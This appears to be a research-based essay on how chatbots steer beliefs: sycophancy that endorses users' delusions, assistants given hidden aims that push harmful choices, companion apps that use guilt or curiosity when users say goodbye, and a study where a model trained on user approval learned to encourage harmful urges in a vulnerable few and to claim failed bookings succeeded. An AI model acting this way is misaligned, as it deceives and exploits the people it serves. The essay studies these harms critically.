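A self-sealing belief is one whose holder takes every objection as further support. Someone who believes in a plot, for example, concludes that officials who deny it must be part of it and that officials who say nothing must be hiding it. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule described conspiracy theories as self-sealing in 2009. Long before that, the philosopher Karl Popper had criticised theories that could explain any outcome.

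Under probability theory, an official denial and official silence cannot both be evidence of a plot. An observation supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose officials would deny a real plot 90 per cent of the time and an imaginary one 80 per cent of the time. A denial then raises the odds of a plot by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. But officials would stay silent 10 per cent of the time about a real plot and 20 per cent of the time about an imaginary one, so silence halves the odds. People can count both as support only by deciding what an observation means after they have seen it.

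The best-known case is now weak evidence. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954. They reported that when the flood didn't come, the members became more committed and began to look for converts. Thomas Kelly studied newly opened archives for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) and concluded that the group had sought converts well before the date and gave up its beliefs soon after it. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group.

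Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting the claim that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction made some conservatives more certain of it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for this "backfire effect" on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that reliably produced it. Some people hold self-sealing beliefs, but most seem to move at least a little towards the facts.

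### What a conversation adds

The writer of a leaflet has to guess what readers will accept. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and readers have a 90 per cent chance of accepting each one. If readers stop at the first step they reject, about 35 in 100 reach the conclusion (0.9¹⁰). In a conversation, people reveal which step they doubt, and the other side, whether a good teacher or a swindler, can argue for it in a different way. One further attempt per step, with the same chance of success, raises the chance of acceptance at each step to 99 per cent, and about 90 people in 100 reach the conclusion.

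A chatbot can have such conversations with millions of people and draw on everything a user has already agreed to. It can mislead a user without planning to. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that only tries to agree with the user's latest remark. In the model, this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is enough to make a perfectly logical person confident of something false.

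The user in the model starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, and the more strongly she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. She assumes it picked the fact at random, so by the standard rule for revising beliefs, each reported fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4).

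Now suppose the chatbot never says anything false, but always reports the fact that best suits what she has just said. When she voices the false claim, it can find a supporting fact unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 36 per cent of the time. So 64 per cent of the replies support her error, compared with 40 per cent from an impartial chatbot. When she voices the true claim, only 16 per cent of the replies support the false one. If p is her confidence in the false claim, then:

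chance that the next fact supports it = 0.64 × p + 0.16 × (1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48 × p

This exceeds one half when p is above about 0.71. Each round of the conversation then tends to take her further from the truth, whereas at lower values of p the conversation tends to bring her back to it. Three misleading facts at the start are enough to raise her confidence from 50 to 77 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99 per cent sure of the false claim. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent facts, half of the simulated users became that sure. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, as did warning users that it might be sycophantic, but neither removed the problem. Warned users were easier to mislead with selected truths than with invented facts, probably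 because selection is harder to detect.

A simulation shows that a person can end up badly wrong without making a logical mistake if they misunderstand how someone chose the evidence. The simulated user has no friend, doctor or newspaper to consult.

### Chatbots and delusions

Since 2025, doctors and researchers have documented people who came to hold outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but carried on anyway.

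Clinical reports of delusions involving chatbots usually include other risk factors. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had a drug-induced manic episode, during which his chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice.

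In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. In 37.5 per cent of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. It often rephrased and extended something the user had said, and told them the idea was unique and had great implications. It sometimes explained away evidence against the user's belief. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average.

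In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined how much users and chatbots influenced each other, using what seem to be largely the same logs. Their model predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion from all the earlier messages that did, with each one's influence fading over time. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. The largest accumulated influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, and on average it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message. The pressure to be consistent thus affects the chatbot too, as its replies tend to fit a delusion that is already in the conversation.

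Inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, so Mehta and colleagues had to rely on the order of the messages. The order shows which messages predict others, but not whether they cause them.

Newer models are sometimes much better than older ones, but not reliably. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 users and had various models write the next reply. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6 per cent of replies. The figure for the original replies was 86.2 per cent, but the researchers had selected those conversations because they were harmful. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure was 50.3 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts,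 failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent if the model was also given 350 earlier messages.

A safety test that evaluates one reply at a time can miss this sort of decline. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that users drift over days or weeks, and the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

### How common is it?

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022. They found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In 64 per cent of these cases, the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely set off new ones. Most of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, when people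 are "hungry for answers", as one of the researchers put it. The researchers could find only chatbot use that a clinician had written down, so the true number is probably higher.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. Some of these users took technical glitches and coincidences as signs that someone was persecuting them, asked the chatbot whether they were right, and treated each yes as proof. The chatbot did this kind of harm more often by endorsing what users already believed than by inventing falsehoods.

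OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts to about 560,000 people. This is the most quoted figure and the largest, but probably the least informative, because it doesn't show what the chatbot contributed. It amounts to about 1 user in 1,400, whereas about 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization, so many of these users may have been ill already.

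*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm from users and their relatives. It found signs of delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The reports came from people who wanted to report harm, so they can't show how common it is. They were also collected through the Human Line Project, a support group that supplied many of the chat logs in the other studies, so this study is not fully independent of those.

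Some psychiatrists see little AI psychosis. John Torous, who works at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came (Harvard, 2026). Even in clear cases, it is uncertain whether the chatbot caused the psychosis, because a person who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot all night. A researcher quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

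### People are not that easy to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that gullibility is rare. People check what they hear against what they already believe and consider who is telling them and why, and they reject good information more often than they accept bad information. In his view, most propaganda fails, and people who believe a wild rumour rarely act on it. In 2016 a rumour spread that a child-abuse ring was operating from a Washington pizzeria. One believer turned up with a gun, but most did nothing or only left a bad review.

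The low rates of chatbot-related psychosis fit this view, but one of Mercier's own experiments suggests where the defences are weak. For *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues had people solve logic problems and give reasons for their answers, then showed them one of their own answers, with its reasons, as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. People examine other people's reasoning far more strictly than their own. A chatbot that expands on a user's idea and repeats it back may therefore avoid the scrutiny that a stranger's idea would get, though none of the studies of chat logs tested this.

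The same adaptability can also weaken false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and remained that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

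The success of these conversations suggests that the beliefs were not fully self-sealing. It also means that learning what someone accepts and building on it is not harmful in itself, though controlled trials have since tested chatbots given worse aims.

It is hard to tell exploitation from learning or ordinary error. A mathematics teacher also leads students step by step to results they would have rejected at the start, so a change of mind doesn't prove that anything went wrong. A better test is whether people still accept the result once they have seen all the steps and any facts the other side left out. A student who goes back over a proof remains convinced. The man with the old car might stop as soon as someone wrote down the total, but even then, he may have made the mistake on his own. To show that a system exploited his reasoning, researchers would need to compare people who dealt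 with it with similar people who didn't, and the chat logs come only from people who did.

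## How far can chatbots steer people, and does personal data help them?

In one controlled trial, assistants with a hidden aim led people to switch to harmful options two to three times as often as a helpful assistant did. Personal data has added much less than many people feared. In the largest trial, with almost 77,000 people, giving a chatbot information about the user raised its effect on political opinions by less than half a percentage point. Telling the chatbot to offer more facts added about five times as much.

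### An adviser with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o, and each person made three decisions with its help. Half made purchasing decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others chose how to handle low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision came with a ready-made description of the user's situation and four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchasing options were a likely scam, a product over the user's budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

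People rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to one of three assistants for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. The first assistant tried to help. The second had a hidden aim. Its prompt offered it 100 points if the user came to favour one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim plus a list of eleven manipulation strategies, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

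| | Helpful | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: rating of the targeted option | 5.5 → 5.7 | 5.5 → 7.0 | 5.9 → 7.6 |
| Purchases: rating of the good option | 6.2 → 7.2 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 6.5 → 5.2 |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
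| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: rating of the targeted option | 6.1 → 5.8 | 5.8 → 7.2 | 6.0 → 6.6 |
| Emotional: rating of the good option | 7.2 → 8.3 | 6.9 → 6.7 | 7.4 → 7.1 |

The percentages are shares of decisions, and the harmful switches include moves from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8 per cent with the helpful assistant and 62.3 per cent with the one with a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

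The list of strategies made no significant difference. The assistant without the list was also instructed to consider the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities that go with their personality, and GPT-4o could probably use most of the strategies without being given them. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. When asked for their general impressions, 13 per cent of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose assistant also had the strategies.

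All three assistants had the user's scores on a short personality test, so the trial can't show whether personal data helped. It also provides little evidence about who is vulnerable. People with lower self-esteem made slightly more harmful switches when shopping, but the researchers tested 27 personal factors, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

The participants were choosing for an imaginary user, among products without brand names, and had nothing to lose. They also had no friend or independent review to consult. An adviser probably has more influence under these conditions than in an ordinary shop.

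### Does more manipulation work better?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about manipulative tactics in a much larger set of trials, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers, most of them from Google DeepMind, asked participants about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. They also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations, and not to deceive in the other half.

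In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8 per cent when it didn't. Yet it usually changed people's minds about equally often with either prompt. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were slightly less likely to change people's minds, though this is only a correlation. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure a chatbot's influence.

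Afterwards, people could act on their new opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try the supplement. They believed these choices were real. Compared with the cards, the model changed opinions on policy and investment, but had mixed effects on opinions about supplements. It changed what people did on only two of six measures. More people signed petitions, and more put their bonus into the investment. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

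### Selling a randomly chosen book

Online sellers have an obvious reason to give a chatbot a hidden aim. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, and the readers expected to receive the book they picked. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books to count as sponsored. When a search page listed these first, 22.4 per cent of people picked one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, the figure was 61.2 per cent, and only 22.3 per cent of those people reported noticing any bias. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, which was not a significant reduction.

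The persuasive chatbots described sponsored books at length and tied them to what the reader had said they liked. They gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added caveats. Readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more personalised descriptions, but presenting the alternatives unfavourably was more strongly linked to that choice. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so neither link proves that the tactic caused the choice. Their information about the reader came from the conversation itself, which suggests that a seller may not need a stored profile.

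The trial shows that a chatbot can change which book people choose, but it doesn't show that they ended up with a worse one. The sponsored books were selected at random, and about a third of people preferred their book to a dollar, whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them to choose it. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

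### Adverts for extraverts

The belief that personal data makes persuasion powerful owes much to earlier research on adverts. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. For example, they used the pages people had liked to find probable extraverts and introverts, and wrote different adverts for each group. Adverts that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than adverts that didn't.

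These are relative gains on very low rates. One campaign, for a beauty shop, reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) also pointed out that the researchers had not assigned people to adverts at random. Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, so two adverts aimed at the same group can reach different members of it. The extra sales might be due to who saw the advert rather than how well it matched their personality. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

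Language models made it easy to write a separate message for each person. According to Akbulut and colleagues, a 2024 study by Matz and others found that messages were more persuasive when a model had tailored them to people's psychological profiles.

For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate set topics online, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details had 81 per cent higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64 per cent of the time. These figures don't isolate the gain from personal data, because they compare a machine that has data with a person who has none. GPT-4 without the details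 did not do significantly better than people, so the details may have helped, but this result doesn't show by how much.

### What personal data adds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to chatbots that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position out of 100 before and after, and an average chatbot changed ratings by about 9 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

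Some of the chatbots had personal data, which the researchers used in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it into the prompt. They trained models on conversations labelled with opinions, reasons and nine details such as age, gender and party. And they had a second model use all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.43. Other changes did more:

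| Change | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model trained on earlier conversations (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, trained differently | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

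Personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive, but the gain is about a fifth of that from instructing it to use facts. One reason may be that a chatbot without a profile can still respond to the doubts a person expresses in the conversation. The trial measured only the added effect of having information about the person beforehand.

The data in the trial also came from a questionnaire. None of these trials gave a chatbot the kind of history a company might have, such as which arguments had worked on a customer before, at what hour and in what mood, so they don't show whether years of behavioural data would help more.

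Records of how other people responded were more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, it chose the best of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.63 points to the effect of leading commercial models, perhaps because their replies vary less, so there is less to choose from.

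A small amount of behavioural data can be enough to steer people's decisions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) recorded how people used AI advice in four tasks, such as judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Using data from 42 to 80 people per task, they trained a small network to predict people's decisions. They then kept the advice the same but altered the explanations that came with it until the network predicted the decision they wanted. New participants became more biased against the groups the researchers had targeted, such as women in the income task, and generally saw nothing wrong with the explanations. The method resembles the one Dezfouli and colleagues used to time rewards in games, and it needed no information about the person it steered.

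### Faster than a champion debater

Facts and evidence seem to persuade people largely through their quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. They changed opinions by 8.3 points, ordinary people by 4.7 and the chatbots by about 13. Practising against the same chatbots didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

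The chatbots wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human length and speed, the chatbots did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

A chatbot can still persuade people when many of these claims are wrong. In the 2025 experiments, telling a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims than the reason the claims persuade people.

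### From opinions to actions

Methods that change people's opinions may not change their behaviour. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who talked to a chatbot about something neutral.

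The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight approaches for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and starting with small commitments gained 20.6. A mixture of all the techniques produced the largest gain in signatures, at 23.7 points.

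This limits what we can conclude from the small gain from personal data, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured that gain only in opinions. Most of the effect on signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while most of the effect on opinions came from people who didn't. Someone who already agrees and needs only a push is a little like a gambler about to place a bet. Behavioural data might be more useful for finding such people than for changing minds, but these trials didn't test that.

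### "Before you go"

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can hold people's attention without arguing for anything. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot before sending a goodbye from a prepared list. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but no real users took part.

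The researchers did this 200 times per app and looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or similar tactics to keep the user in the conversation. These tactics appeared in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. The average for these five was 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used them. The audit can't show whether anyone designed these replies or the models had learned to talk that way.

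In logs of real conversations, users said goodbye in only 11.5 per cent of chats with Flourish and 23.2 per cent of chats with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the other five apps say goodbye at similar rates, those apps would send manipulative replies to goodbyes in roughly 4 to 9 of every 100 conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, so heavy users may see these replies more often.

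De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
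| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People who got the hint stayed out of curiosity. Some who got the other replies wrote back out of anger, usually briefly. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Many people kept talking out of politeness, and in about three quarters of the conversations people repeated that they were leaving.

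The best tactic gained less than a minute and a half, and participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, not because they wanted to stop. But a real app can try again after every message, and it doesn't need to predict when someone wants to stop, because the user says so. The tactics may also backfire, since in a later experiment they made people more inclined to give up the app.

### Ten months later

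Most of a chatbot's influence on opinions seems to fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to chatbots and human persuaders, most of them about ten months earlier. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the conversations about conspiracy theories that Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied, however, the effect had not shrunk after two months.

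Lasting effects on behaviour are even less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a chatbot or professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither earlier request had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

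A single large donation or purchase can still matter, but how someone handles a one-pound bonus is weak evidence of how they would treat their savings. The trials also paid participants for their attention, and most conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. Outside a study, many people would end the conversation sooner, though some talk to a companion chatbot every day for months. Repeated contact might increase a chatbot's influence or teach people to distrust it, but none of these trials followed anyone through months of regular use.

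Bigger trials can't fill all of these gaps, because researchers must not cause people serious harm to measure it. Evidence about lost savings or long dependence on a chatbot will have to come mostly from companies' records and from people who have already been hurt.

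## Do systems come to exploit vulnerable people without being told to?

In most of the trials of persuasive chatbots, the chatbot steered people because researchers had told it to. A system might also come to exploit people when its developers ask only for clicks or approval. It may pick up signs of a vulnerable state, such as depression or a gambling problem, because they help to predict clicks. Or a system rewarded over a long period may change people so that they become easier to satisfy. Simulations support parts of this account. At least two live chatbots also became more flattering or effusive after training on users' approval, but that doesn't establish that either learned to single out vulnerable people.

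### A signal nobody asked for

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, call a person vulnerable if a lasting or temporary psychological state makes it particularly hard for them to choose freely and with the consequences in mind. Their main example is depression. A feed built to maximise engagement shows people more of what they linger on. This is harmless for someone who likes taco recipes, but a depressed person may linger on sad posts, and seeing more of them might make the depression worse.

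Suppose a betting app has 1,000 users, 20 of whom have a gambling problem. Those 20 click on 30 per cent of the offers they see, and everyone else clicks on 2 per cent. Sixteen of the 20 often deposit money after midnight, as do 49 of the other 980. If the app shows every user one offer, it can expect clicks from about 9 per cent of these 65 people, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A model trained to predict clicks will therefore learn to favour people who deposit money after midnight. About five in six of this group's clicks will come from people with a gambling problem, even though the app has no record of who has one.

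Researchers have found signs of depression in people's social media posts, text messages and phone sensor data. But Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that many of these studies use online behaviour as a stand-in for a diagnosis, and that their models often work poorly in other settings. They also cite press reports of a leaked Facebook document about identifying teenagers who felt "worthless" or "insecure". That would be deliberate profiling rather than a model learning to detect vulnerability by accident.

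To detect accidental signals, they propose that auditors ask four questions:

1. Do the training data contain enough information to reveal the vulnerability? A model can't extract information that isn't there.
2. Does the model treat vulnerable people differently? An auditor could compare its scores for people with and without low impulse control, or check whether it picks out the same people as a second model built to detect low impulse control.
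3. Has the model formed an internal representation of the vulnerability? An auditor could feed it records from both groups and see whether the activity in its inner layers separates them.
4. Does the model give a lot of weight to features that experts associate with the vulnerability?

Strümke and colleagues did not run these tests. The second question matters most to users, because harm depends on how the model treats them. The third is hard to interpret. In the betting example, the model's inner layers would separate the two groups to some extent just by encoding night-time deposits. Altering that signal inside the model and checking whether the offers change would give better evidence that the model uses it.

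The tests also need data on who is vulnerable. Strümke and colleagues consider collecting such data too risky and suggest generating artificial records from psychological descriptions instead, but an audit based on those records would be no more accurate than the descriptions. Auditors need access to the model as well. Companies rarely give it to outsiders, and in practice only regulators can demand it.

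### Changing the person to suit the feed

A recommender can also raise engagement by changing what people like. Suppose the nurse gives cooking videos 6 units of engagement every evening. She gives angry political clips only 4 at first, but after three evenings of watching them her tastes change and she gives them 9.

A system that considers one evening at a time will always choose cooking, which totals 60 over ten evenings. A system that maximises the ten-evening total will choose politics, because 3 × 4 + 7 × 9 = 75. Its developers never asked it to change her tastes. By her original tastes, ten evenings of politics are worth only 40.

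Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and users valued a video more the closer it lay to their own direction. All the users started out with similar tastes. The researchers also placed two regions elsewhere on the circle. Users with tastes in those regions would choose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged.

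They then trained a short-sighted recommender and a long-term one, and scored each by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The random feed was a rough stand-in for how people change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
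| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards one of the predictable regions. Judged by their original tastes, what they ended up watching had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. Adding the other two scores to the training reward largely prevented the shift, but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent.

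Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender, so it can't show how often that is true in reality. They also point out that people's tastes change for good reasons. A penalty for changing tastes would discourage a recommender from introducing someone to opera, even if they came to love it.

A company can't look up its users' true tastes, so the researchers also tested whether a model trained on past choices could estimate the damage. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the damage. Measured by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender's true score was −0.08, but the model estimated it at 1.28.

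### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, brought the two ideas together in an experiment with chatbots. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, who were themselves language models. There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it.
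- In booking conversations, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed, but users couldn't see the failure.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings afterwards if they had tried it.
- In political conversations, users approved of strong agreement with their views.

The model behaved well at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, playing down risks and agreeing with extreme political views.

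Not everyone in therapy rewards bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice.

A simple example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose encouraging a harmful urge gains a point of approval from a user who welcomes it and loses a point from anyone else. If 2 out of 100 users welcome it, encouraging everyone gains 2 points and loses 98, while encouraging only those two gains 2 points and loses none. Training therefore favours using any cue that identifies them. In the main experiment, the cue was a background description implying that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held without such an obvious cue.

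The researchers tried two main countermeasures. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

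Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the manipulation. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the therapy model scored no worse on them than before training. Adding safety examples improved test scores but did not make the therapy conversations much safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that most attempts to train manipulation out of models have had mixed success, and that rewarding truthful answers can teach models subtler deception.

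This early result depends on its assumptions. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and approval was the only reward apart from the added safety examples. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group if its members reward harmful replies and the model can recognise them. It doesn't show how many real people behave like that. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, didn't make the model significantly more harmful, although theory suggests it should. Williams and colleagues think their training method was too unstable to show the effect.

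### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

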